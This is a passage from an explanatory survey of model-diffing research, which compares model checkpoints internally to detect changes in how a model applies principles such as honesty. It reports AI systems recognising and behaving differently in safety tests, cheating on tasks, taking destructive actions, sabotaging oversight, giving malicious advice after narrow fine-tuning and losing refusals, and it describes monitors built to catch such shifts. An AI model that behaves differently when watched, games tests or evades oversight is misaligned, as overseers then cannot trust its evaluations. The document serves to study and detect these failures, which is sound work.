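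A strong feature may still have no effect on a particular task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured what each feature contributes to one task, choosing the correct verb form after a subject, as in "the keys are" instead of "the keys is". A feature's indirect effect (IE) is how much the model's preference for the correct form would weaken if researchers set the feature to zero. The relative indirect effect is the later checkpoint's share of the total:

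$$\text{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{\text{late}}|}{|\text{IE}_i^{\text{early}}| + |\text{IE}_i^{\text{late}}|}.$$

If removing a feature weakens the preference by 0.2 at the early checkpoint and 0.6 at the late one, the result is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75. This measure is closer to what the company needs than the relative decoder norm, because two chatbots could represent deception equally strongly but use it differently in their answers. However, the measure doesn't show reversals, because it uses absolute values. A feature that used to help by 0.4 and now hurts by 0.4 scores 0.5, the same as a feature whose effect hasn't changed.

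Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion weights each. Pythia's accuracy on the task rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Accuracy then stayed stable until training ended at 286 billion tokens, but the features behind it kept changing. Early in training, the model relied more on features for fragments of words, such as the ending "-ists", and later more on features for grammatical categories. Many of the 100 most important features mattered mainly at 4 billion tokens or mainly at the end, although accuracy was about the same at both points.

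In BLOOM, a multilingual model, shared features increasingly replaced features for individual languages, especially among languages with Latin script. This continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off. Wilam similarly found drift in a code model that left its performance on the task about the same.

These studies covered small models and simple tasks. Bayazit and colleagues also estimated the indirect effects from gradients instead of removing every feature, and they acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can affect the conclusions. Following more checkpoints also takes longer. Training on two checkpoints of a model this size took about 6 hours on one high-end GPU, and training on three took about 12.

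### Checkpoints of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, uses a fixed dictionary to compare checkpoints. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a checkpoint from post-training, the stages after the base model, and confirmed that the reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable on other checkpoints. It then compared an early post-training checkpoint with the final model on eight sets of prompts. Four sets tempted the model to misbehave, one asked for its opinions and one tested for sycophancy. The other two, pretraining documents and ordinary chat questions, served mainly as controls.

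Features for fake or fictional content were among those that grew most on the four misbehaviour sets. The table gives the ranks of the four features that Anthropic singled out, with a dash for any rank outside the top ten.

| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
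| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

Anthropic concluded that the model's internal recognition that test scenarios were artificial had grown stronger during training. It thinks the ability to recognise tests may have existed near the start of post-training and then become more prominent. Logit difference amplification, a separate method that compares the models' outputs, also pointed to evaluation awareness.

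The clearest evidence comes from the synthetic honeypots, which are invented situations with an opportunity to do something wrong. The researchers measured features only on the honeypot prompts, so the growth can't come from the model's own remarks about being in a test. Such remarks could contribute to the growth in the other three sets, where the measurements included the model's answers. But the honeypots closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, which might make the result less general.

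The four features account for only 10 of the 40 places in these top-ten lists. Other places went to features for colons in data files, fragments of words and the syntax of a programming language. The feature that grew most on financial crimes was labelled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". Finding evaluation awareness in these lists therefore required human judgement, and people had labelled all four features by hand.

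Anthropic then tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour by subtracting the four features and ten other directions related to fiction or testing, one at a time, while the model responded to 100 honeypot prompts. Without subtraction, the model mentioned in over 80% of its answers that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the directions made such remarks less common, and subtracting some of them raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8–9% at most. None of ten random features caused misbehaviour when subtracted, so the effect does not seem to come from disturbing the model in general.

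The sycophancy prompts are closest to the company's question. Features for explanations and factual information grew on these prompts, and Anthropic connects this increase to behavioural tests showing that the model had become less sycophantic. But the feature with the second-largest increase was labelled "Helpful, accommodating assistant responses", which might suggest the opposite. From this list alone, it would have been hard to tell whether the model had become more or less sycophantic.

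Some features also became weaker. On the honeypots, these included one for mystical and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed, but it warns that this does not rule out strategic deception.

The card's account of the comparison omits the early checkpoint's training step, the layer number and the size of the dictionary. One feature is numbered 1,016,802, so the dictionary probably contains more than a million features.

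### Why the comparison was harder with Claude Mythos Preview

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic tried to explain changes in behaviour between the base model and the final one. The researchers collected transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had each model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and took excessive initiative more often than the base model, but was slightly less likely to deceive or take destructive actions.

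The researchers had difficulty tracing these changes to particular features. The effect of steering with a feature often changed during post-training, and they found no clear correlation between a feature's effect and the change in its activity. This is a serious problem for a method that ranks features by how much their activity changes. If a feature's average strength rose from 2 to 4 while the effect of each unit of strength fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the feature would rank high among the increases even though its total effect had fallen from 0.6 to 0.4.

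A feature's effect can also differ from what its label suggests. In one transcript, Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials that it did not have. When the researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model searched less because it refused to continue. It also searched less when they weakened the feature, because it used ordinary methods to do the task. An auditor who saw this feature grow between two checkpoints could not assume that the newer model was more likely to misbehave.

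Anthropic got a clearer result from directions it had chosen in advance. On the same texts, directions for careful personas, such as "cautious" and "analytical", were more active in the final model than in the base model, while those for emotions were mostly similar. Steering an earlier version of Mythos Preview towards the careful personas made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Anthropic considers this consistent with post-training having taught the model to deliberate before acting. The company could likewise choose a direction for honest criticism in advance and follow it from one checkpoint to the next, but somebody would first have to suspect a change in honesty.

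In describing the failed search, the researchers don't name any of the features whose effects changed or give figures for the correlation, so readers can't judge how thorough the search was. In some cases, the researchers found a simpler explanation by searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the misbehaviour, which turned up examples that had reinforced very similar behaviour. If the company suspected that its new chatbot praised weak business plans, it could search its training data for such praise before training any dictionary.

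## What a changed reading of a principle would look like inside a model

A search of the training data might show why the new chatbot praises weak business plans, but not whether it still represents such praise as deceptive. A model's reading of a written principle consists of which cases it treats as covered and what it does about them. Two versions that flatter users equally can read the same principle differently. One may no longer represent the praise as misleading, while the other does but praises the plan anyway.

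No published study seems to have tested whether model diffing can detect a change in how a model interprets a written principle when the wording stays the same. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which borrows from legal theory on reading statutes, calls the ambiguity of written rules for AI systems largely unexplored. The available evidence comes from studies of related questions, such as what fine-tuning does to a model's representations of truth, harm and refusal.

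### Five changes behind one answer

Suppose the chatbot is about to give a misleading answer in some case $x$, and that it gives an honest one instead whenever this score is positive:

$$s(x) = w\,z(x) - c\,k(x).$$

$z(x)$ is the strength of the model's deception feature, $w$ is how strongly the later layers respond to that feature, $k(x)$ is the strength of a feature for the user's hopes, and $c$ is the weight of those hopes. For the weak business plan, the old chatbot has $z = 2$, $w = 1$, $k = 1$ and $c = 1.5$. The score is 0.5, so the chatbot mentions the gap in the budget. Real models don't follow a rule this simple, but the formula shows how five different changes could produce the same praise.

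| Change | In the example | New score | Method best suited to detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deception feature is active on different cases | $z$ falls from 2 to 1 on omissions | −0.5 | A fixed dictionary, applied to matched cases |
| Its direction shifts | It turns by 60 degrees, and the later layers, which have not turned, pick up half of it | −0.5 | The angle between a crosscoder's two decoder vectors, or stage-wise diffing |
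| It has less effect downstream | $w$ falls from 1 to 0.5 | −0.5 | Steering or ablation in both versions |
| A competing consideration weighs more | $c$ rises from 1.5 to 2.5 | −0.5 | Cases that vary the conflict and nothing else |
| A new feature appears | A feature for users who want encouragement subtracts 1 | −0.5 | A crosscoder with BatchTopK or reserved places |

On an outright lie with $z = 5$ and everything else as before, the score stays positive after every one of these changes, so a test made up only of outright lies would miss them all. The results differ when the case involves a false sales figure ($z = 4$) and an anxious user ($k = 2$). If the deception feature has only stopped covering omissions, the score is $4 - 3 = 1$ and the chatbot still corrects the figure. If the user's hopes have gained weight, the score is $4 - 5 = -1$ and it doesn't. If the company knew which change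 had taken place, it would know which other cases to check.

### Old concepts on new cases

As Minder and colleagues concede, a crosscoder cannot tell a new concept from an old one that has become active on new cases.

The chat version of Gemma 2 2B has more than one refusal feature. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes, with an activation of about 48 on "I really don't like french people!" and 0 on a question about how to build a bomb. A rule such as "refuse harmful requests" therefore need not correspond to a single feature. A retrained model could tolerate stereotypes more while refusing just as many questions about bombs, and a test built around weapons would not detect the change.

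The crosscoder assigned both features to the chat model alone, but the base model may well have had a concept of stereotypes that it hadn't connected to refusing. Base models sometimes refuse too. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was given harmful requests, 21% of its responses opened with a refusal. So a refusal feature that looks exclusive to the chat model might be an old concept that more prompts now trigger. Testing this would require applying a dictionary trained on the base model to both versions, using the same prompts.

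### Directions that turn

An early hint of shifted concepts came from a few thousand shared features in Claude 3 Sonnet whose two decoder vectors had a very low or negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in new ways, but they did not investigate. An auditor who sorts features only by relative decoder norm would classify these features as shared and never examine them.

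Later work makes shared features with poorly aligned directions look less promising. In smaller models of the same kind, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that these features were often active only in specific contexts and on single tokens. Whether praise for a business plan is deceptive depends on the whole conversation, so a feature for one word is unlikely to reveal a changed reading. The researchers also generated artificial activations in which they rotated the shared features between two imaginary models, and this reproduced the spread towards low and negative similarities. They take this as support for interpreting such features as "same features, used differently". But the experiment doesn't show that rotation in real models changes what a feature does, because later layers can adjust to the rotation.

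Researchers who already know which concept they want to study don't need the dictionary. They average a model's activations on true statements, subtract the average on false ones, and treat the result as the model's direction for truth. Du and colleagues computed this direction for the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that it barely differed between them. A classifier built from the base model's direction sorted true from false statements in the chat model's activations about as well as one built from the chat model's own direction. Their accuracy differed by at most 3.8 percentage points on each of six sets of statements.

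Removing the chat model's own refusal direction from its activations cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, whereas removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Removing the direction found in a third version, which another team had fine-tuned from the same base model, cut them to 36%. This suggests that different rounds of fine-tuning produce related but not identical refusal directions, although the comparison was between two models fine-tuned separately from the same base, not between a model and its successor.

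The statements in these tests were simple facts, such as which country a city is in, so the results don't show that a rule about honesty is safer from reinterpretation than a rule about refusing. The company's new chatbot could represent the weakness of a business plan exactly as the old one did and still differ on whether keeping quiet about it is deceptive.

Directions related to harmfulness appear to move more. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned five models on harmful data and found that these directions turned by 54.4 degrees on average (a cosine similarity of 0.58). The models' probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. With the study's defence added during training, the directions turned by only 20.4 degrees.

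A direction can also rotate for reasons unrelated to training. *Representations in Motion* (2026) computed the direction for truth in the same model when it was answering honestly and when it was lying. In the middle layers, the lying direction rotated away from the honest one. If the company measures the direction while the old chatbot is giving frank feedback and the new one is flattering, it might find a rotation that either version would have shown on switching from candour to flattery. The company could reduce this risk by having both chatbots read the same statements under the same instruction to answer honestly.

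The broadest study of moral concepts is *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, by Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026). They used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They computed a direction for each foundation from about 200 short scenarios per foundation, in seven base models and their chat versions, with 7 to 70 billion weights. They then checked how well each direction separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation from posts about mere social norms.

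All five directions worked in every base model, so the moral concepts were present before fine-tuning. Post-training then changed how clearly they stood out, with different effects in each family. The separation for care grew by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B, and the separation for sanctity grew by 0.25 in Mistral 7B. All five separations shrank in Qwen 2.5 7B, by between 0.09 and 0.34, and little changed in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training selectively rewires moral structure that pretraining already produced.

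The study also looked for the dictionary features closest to each direction. The match was strong for fairness and loyalty in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and stronger for care and sanctity in the chat version. A model with more emphasis on care could conceivably read "do not deceive the user" more leniently when the truth would hurt. But the study did not test how the models apply any rule, and part of the shift may come from the dictionaries, which seem to have been trained separately for the two versions.

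### The same concept with a different effect

A new version of a model may represent a concept as the previous version did but act on it differently. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that three chat models represent whether a request is harmful mainly at the last token of the user's message, and whether to refuse it mainly at the last token before the answer. The researchers scored each request by how much closer its activation was to the average activation for harmful requests than to the average for harmless ones.

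Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The fine-tuned model accepted harmful requests it had not seen in training, but the harmfulness score of those requests hardly changed. Someone comparing activations at the end of the user's message would have concluded that the model's representation of harm was intact, even though its behaviour had reversed. They observed something similar for the representation of refusal. The change that reversed the behaviour must therefore lie somewhere that neither score measures, perhaps in how the model uses these signals when it writes the answer.

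This is hard to reconcile with a rotation of 54 degrees, though the models, training data and measurements differ. If researchers recompute the averages in the fine-tuned model, a score based on closeness to them will stay the same even if every activation has rotated by the same angle. The harmfulness score may then show only that the model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones, possibly along a different direction.

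Research on honesty has also found that a model can have a concept without acting on it. Fine-tuned models often invent answers to questions they could previously have admitted they couldn't answer. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) trained simple classifiers on a base model's activations to distinguish questions it could answer from those it couldn't. The classifiers still worked well when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model. Only 60 further training steps restored much of the lost honesty, which fits the study's conclusion that the model still represented the distinction but no longer expressed it in its answers.

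It is debatable whether such cases are changed readings. A model that represents a request as harmful and then complies seems to be disregarding a rule more than reinterpreting it. Both end in compliance, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish them, but the model's internal representations could help. If the company's new chatbot no longer represents flattery as deceptive, it may need more examples of what the rule covers. If it still represents flattery as deceptive but flatters users anyway, the company should first check what its training rewarded.

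To measure a change in effect, researchers need to intervene in both versions. Yu and colleagues steered each model along its own moral directions and recorded how far its answers to a moral questionnaire moved. The effect was about 3.5 times as large in the chat version as in the base version for Llama 3.1 8B, and about 20 times as large for Mistral. For the Qwen models, it was two to four times smaller in the chat version. Because each model was steered along its own directions and at its own best layer, these figures combine a change in effect with a change in direction. The company could separate the two by adding the same vector at the same layer in both chatbots.

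### Competing considerations and new features

Principles conflict, so a reading of them includes which one gives way. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) studies the internal margin by which a model favours one value over another under a written constitution. One of its constitutions has six principles (honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, privacy, autonomy and fairness) and five rules for resolving conflicts, including one for honesty against helpfulness. The study reverses the priority of a single pair of values and leaves the other clauses unchanged. Each clause has three wordings, and the clauses appear in five orders, which makes it harder to mistake a reaction to phrasing for a change of priority.

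This is the nearest published work to the company's problem, but it varies the text and keeps the model fixed. The company would instead have to give both chatbots the same constitution and compare their margins between honesty and helpfulness. The same controls for wording and order would apply, since a margin that shrinks under one phrasing and grows under another would be poor evidence of a new priority.

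Studies of model outputs give some idea of when training sets such priorities. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked checkpoints of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' answers quickly. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. The same model became 15 points more supportive when trained on synthetic instructions instead.

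Bhatia and colleagues report that standard preference training afterwards changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets express much the same values. But in their own results, one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 27 points, more than the 15 points from supervised fine-tuning on immigration. A company looking for a shift in priorities should probably compare the checkpoints around supervised fine-tuning first, but it should still check the later ones.

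Crosscoders have found features exclusive to one model when comparing different developers' models, such as the political features in Qwen and Llama, but few or none when comparing successive fine-tuned versions of one model. Something that looks like a new or sharper concept may also be a trace of the training itself. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fine-tuned five models on wrong answers and trained classifiers to tell honest from dishonest conditions by the models' activations. Before fine-tuning, the best classifiers scored between 0.725 and 0.838, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning raised the scores by 0.162 to 0.275, and for four of the models the classifiers stayed above 0.99 on a different set of questions.

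According to the study, the classifiers may be detecting a signature of fine-tuning rather than a clearer concept of honesty in the models. Repeating the experiment with models fine-tuned on correct answers in the same style would help distinguish these explanations. If the classifiers separate those models just as well, the original result is little evidence of a change in how the models represent honesty.

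### An invented example: the deception feature

Suppose the company has a dictionary of features trained on its old chatbot, including one labelled "deception". It writes 100 exchanges that contain an outright lie and 100 that mislead by leaving something out. It then runs all of them through the old and new versions of the chatbot and counts how often the feature is active in each.

| Cases | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
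|---|---|---|
| Outright lies | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Misleading omissions | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

For the omissions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.065,$$

so a gap of 0.40 is about six standard errors. (Because both versions receive the same cases, a stricter calculation would count how many individual cases changed. Even in the least favourable arrangement, the gap is about four standard errors.) Chance is not a plausible explanation. Yet a test made only of lies would show no difference whatever, and a test with 95 lies and 5 omissions would show an expected drop from 89 active cases to 87, which nobody would notice.

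Before the company concludes that its chatbot has stopped treating omissions as deceptive, it has to rule out simpler explanations, such as the dictionary fitting the new chatbot worse. The steady 90% on lies is evidence against a general failure, but the fit could have worsened only on omissions. The company should therefore compare the dictionary's reconstruction errors on the old and new chatbots for those 100 cases, not for average text. It could also train a second dictionary on the new chatbot and apply it to the old one. If the fall appears with only one dictionary, the dictionary is the more likely cause.

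The feature may also have split, so that the new chatbot represents lies and omissions separately and the old feature covers only lies. The company can look for another feature that has become more active on the omissions that no longer activate the old one. If the dictionary has no such feature, the company can train a simple classifier on each version's activations to distinguish misleading omissions from complete answers. If the classifier for the new version is as accurate as the one for the old version, the new chatbot still represents the distinction, but in a different way. Ablating the new representation would then show whether it still makes the chatbot more candid.

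Finally, the threshold may have moved relative to the feature's activations. Say the feature counts as active above a strength of 1.0, and that in the old chatbot it typically reaches 5 on lies, 1.2 on omissions and 0.4 on honest answers. If all activations along this direction become a quarter weaker, these become 3.75, 0.9 and 0.3. The feature then no longer counts as active on omissions, although the proportions between the three strengths are unchanged. The company should therefore compare the full range of strengths, or set a separate threshold for each version so that the same share of honest answers, say 5%, crosses it, and then count again.

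### Whether an internal change is a change of reading

Suppose the fall holds up under every check, but both chatbots still mention the missing information in all 100 omission cases. It would still be unclear whether the new chatbot reads the rule differently from the old one.

On one view, a model's reading of a principle is a set of dispositions to judge cases, so an internal change that alters no verdict doesn't change the reading. Similarly, rebuilding a calculator with different circuits doesn't change what its plus key means. Bhatia and colleagues take a similar approach to measuring values. They describe values as latent positions behind a model's answers, but define a model's value on a topic as its expected probabilities of supporting, staying neutral or opposing across a set of prompts. By that definition, two models with the same probabilities have the same value even if their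 internals differ. The view also gives a sensible result for representational drift. If a code model replaces most of the neurons it uses to represent loops but still predicts the same tokens, its understanding of Python hasn't changed.

The obvious reply is that a disposition also covers untested cases. Suppose the deception feature in the formula falls from 3.5 to 2.5 on an omission. With an ordinary user ($k = 1$), the score drops from 2 to 1, and the chatbot is candid both times. With an anxious user ($k = 2$), it drops from 0.5 to −0.5, and the chatbot is no longer candid. If all 100 test cases involved ordinary users, the verdicts would be identical even though the disposition had changed. On this account, an internal difference is evidence about how the model would answer questions nobody has asked yet, which is why its timing relative to behaviour matters so much.

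However, the reply doesn't show that the internal difference is by itself a change of reading. Later layers might compensate for the weaker feature in every possible conversation, and a defender of dispositions would then say that the reading had stayed the same. No finite set of tests could establish that later layers always compensate.

A more demanding view counts the reasons for a judgment as part of the reading. Imagine that both chatbots point out the gap in the budget, one because silence would mislead the user and the other because training rewarded it for listing financial risks. They agree on every business plan, but they may disagree when a user choosing a builder doesn't know that the glowing reviews were paid for, since that is misleading but has little to do with budgets. A defender of dispositions can accept this example, because the different reasons lead to different verdicts.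 The two views conflict only over models that would agree in every possible case but for different reasons.

The dispute mostly affects how an auditor words a finding. Internal evidence alone can support the claim that the deception feature is active on fewer misleading omissions. To claim that the chatbot reads the rule more narrowly, the auditor needs at least some cases in which the two versions, without steering, treat an omission differently. The company can use the internal result to choose those cases. It would start with omissions where the feature is no longer active and make the users more anxious.

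### Better, worse or authorised

Establishing that a model's reading of a principle has changed doesn't show whether the new reading is better. If the company swapped the labels of its two chatbots, the 40-point fall would become a 40-point rise, and nothing in the activations would show which version was correct. The old chatbot may have been too strict, treating every summary that left out a trivial cost as a deception. Whether 70 of 100 was closer to the truth than 30 depends on how many of those omissions were deceptive under the rule, and people have to decide that.

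The rule's wording may not settle how the chatbots interpret it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that an instruction to be "just" leaves a model's task vague, and that its interpretation will depend on culture and probably vary by language and era. Adding rules about how to interpret the rule helps only partly, because those rules are also stated in general terms and need interpreting themselves, a point the paper quotes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. If the company adds "omissions count as deception when they matter to the user's decision", its chatbots can still differ over which omissions matter.

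Whether a change was authorised depends on facts outside the model. Two companies could end up with identical old and new versions of a chatbot. In one, a policy team decided that the chatbot need not offer criticism unless the user asks for it, and told the people who rated its answers. In the other, a reward based on thumbs-up ratings produced the same weights by accident. Every diffing method would give the same result for both companies. Telling which change was authorised would require records of who decided what, and of the instructions and data that followed.

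*Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests combining written principles with examples that illustrate them, the more diverse the better. Decided examples would also give the company a standard other than the older version. If its policy team had ruled on the 100 omissions before the retraining and found that 65 broke the rule, the company could check each chatbot against those 65 cases.

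## Whether internal comparison reveals a change before behaviour does

Testing each chatbot on decided cases would reveal a changed reading once it alters the answers. Comparing internal representations would be more valuable if it revealed the change before then, but "before" can mean three things. A feature may shift at an earlier checkpoint than the answers do. It may also shift with fewer of the training examples that cause the change. For example, the feature might shift when 5% of the training data is flattering, while the answers change only at 25%. Or the comparison may come before anyone has run the right behavioural test. A diff of the two GPT-4o versions might have given early warning only because no pre-release test measured sycophancy.

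Internal comparison may reveal a change before the tests do only because the testers have not tried the right prompt. Unlike a lead in training time or dose, this lead depends on the testers rather than the model, and one good prompt about a weak business plan would be enough to show the change in behaviour. The lead can still matter in practice. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that people can only write tests for risks they have already thought of.

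Even if internal comparison reveals a change earlier or at a lower dose than behavioural tests do, that lead depends on how many answers the testers sample. If none of $N$ independent answers shows misbehaviour, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about $3/N$. Finding no misbehaviour in 400 answers is therefore compatible with a true rate of 0.75%, or 7,500 in a million answers.

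### Emergent misalignment

Most of the evidence on timing comes from studies of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow subject also starts to misbehave in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

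In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI also made models misaligned by training them on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. The researchers scored each model on 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers also made it misaligned, even without bad examples to imitate.

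The researchers looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o by applying their fixed dictionary to the model before and after fine-tuning and ranking the features by how much their average strength rose on the 44 prompts. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

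Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. On their account, the misbehaviour spreads because these characters do other bad things too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity. Steering an aligned model with single features caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned.

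### Persona features at low doses

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of right and wrong answers, each containing 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5% (300 bad examples), when the misalignment score was still 0%.

A score of 0% does not mean the behaviour was absent. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, Aranguri and McGrath (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice of which 5% was bad. On one unrelated prompt, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Llama 3.2 1B is much smaller than GPT-4o, but if GPT-4o behaved similarly, its misbehaviour at 5% bad data was too rare for the evaluation to catch. The feature would then have been a more sensitive measure of a change that had already reached the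 outputs.

As the share of bad code in the training data increased, the models began to write insecure code more often than at baseline before they showed broader kinds of misbehaviour. A developer who tested the models on the task that the training data covered might also have detected the change without a dictionary.

Wang and colleagues also knew which feature to watch, because they had selected it using models trained entirely on bad data, including the same code. To see whether an auditor could find it without a test for misalignment, they ranked the features again by how much their activation rose on samples of the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and three features for sarcasm came 45th, 47th and 73rd, so an auditor who read the top hundred labels would have found all four. But this ranking was averaged over nine datasets that contained only bad answers. If only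 5% of the answers were bad, the features would probably rank lower, and an auditor who suspected nothing would not know which behaviour to look for when steering with them.

Ranking by activation may not be the best way to find such features either. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compared this method with ranking by attribution, an estimate of how much each feature contributes to the output. More of the top 100 features by attribution than by activation could steer a model towards or away from misalignment. OpenAI expects ranking by activation to find even fewer relevant features after broader fine-tuning, the kind its chatbot went through.

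In one case, an internal feature revealed a change that one test missed, but the model's behaviour had already changed. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests, its misalignment score stayed at 0%, but the toxic persona feature became more active. They call this suggestive evidence of an early warning. However, other tests found that the same model more often sabotaged oversight and gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have.

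The feature can also stay inactive while the answers get worse. After only 5 to 10 steps of training on human-written answers, some versions of GPT-4o had moderate to high misalignment scores, yet the toxic persona feature was hardly active. A monitor that tracked only this feature would have missed the decline. Those versions were often incoherent, and in checkpoints that stayed below the researchers' limit for incoherence, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. Wang and colleagues suspect a different effect, in which the model produces garbled answers and the grader mislabels some of them as malicious.

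When the researchers retrained a misaligned model on correct health advice, its misaligned answers fell to 0.5%, but the feature did not return to its original level. The remaining difference could be a false alarm, or the model could still have a tendency to misbehave. When they retrained the model on secure code instead, some kinds of misbehaviour persisted on broader tests, so a low score on the 44 prompts does not prove a full recovery.

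The feature might also give a warning before training starts. Steering the original GPT-4o with it made the bad-advice datasets easier for the model to predict, which suggests training on them would strengthen the feature. The size of this improvement separated incorrect from correct datasets well (an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.91, where 1 is perfect). If the company can read the data, though, checking a sample of the answers would be a more direct way to find bad advice.

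### Timing within a training run

Mixing experiments compare finished models, so they can't show that an internal signal appears before the behaviour changes. To show that, researchers have to measure both the signal and the behaviour at many checkpoints of one training run.

Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour in models with a rank-one adapter, and a sudden rotation of the direction that the adapter learns. Their measure compares the path into a training step with the path out of it:

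$$c_t = \cos\left(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\right),$$

where $v_t$ is the adapter's vector at step $t$. If the vector moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 0), the path is straight and the result is −1. If it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1), it turns a corner and the result is 0. A complete reversal gives +1.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the measurement on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, training it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. A spike appeared near step 200 of the first phase but in neither of the later ones, even though the share of misaligned answers dropped sharply within the first 40 examples of safe advice. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. They conclude that the rotation does not consistently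 accompany misaligned behaviour. Because the rotation occurred only once, it may have more to do with the start of an adapter's training than with misalignment. A run that begins with safe advice would be a suitable control.

Other researchers choose their directions before any model has become misaligned. The best-known example is *Persona Vectors*, by Chen and colleagues (2025). According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), researchers using this method prompt a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The resulting vectors predicted and controlled the changes in personality that narrow fine-tuning produced. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also extracts its directions in advance, and contrasts this with work that extracted them from models that were already misaligned.

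The best evidence on timing comes from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, in which Nghiem, Ho and colleagues tracked seven directions of this kind: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They computed the directions in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, then fine-tuned each model on several datasets. Every 10 steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded how far its average activation had moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted to runs on other datasets used these seven numbers to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

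They tested this monitor on 468 checkpoints from three new datasets. They classed a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 met that threshold. They also tried simpler signals, including a persona vector for evil modelled on those of Chen and colleagues.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
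| Persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Small sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

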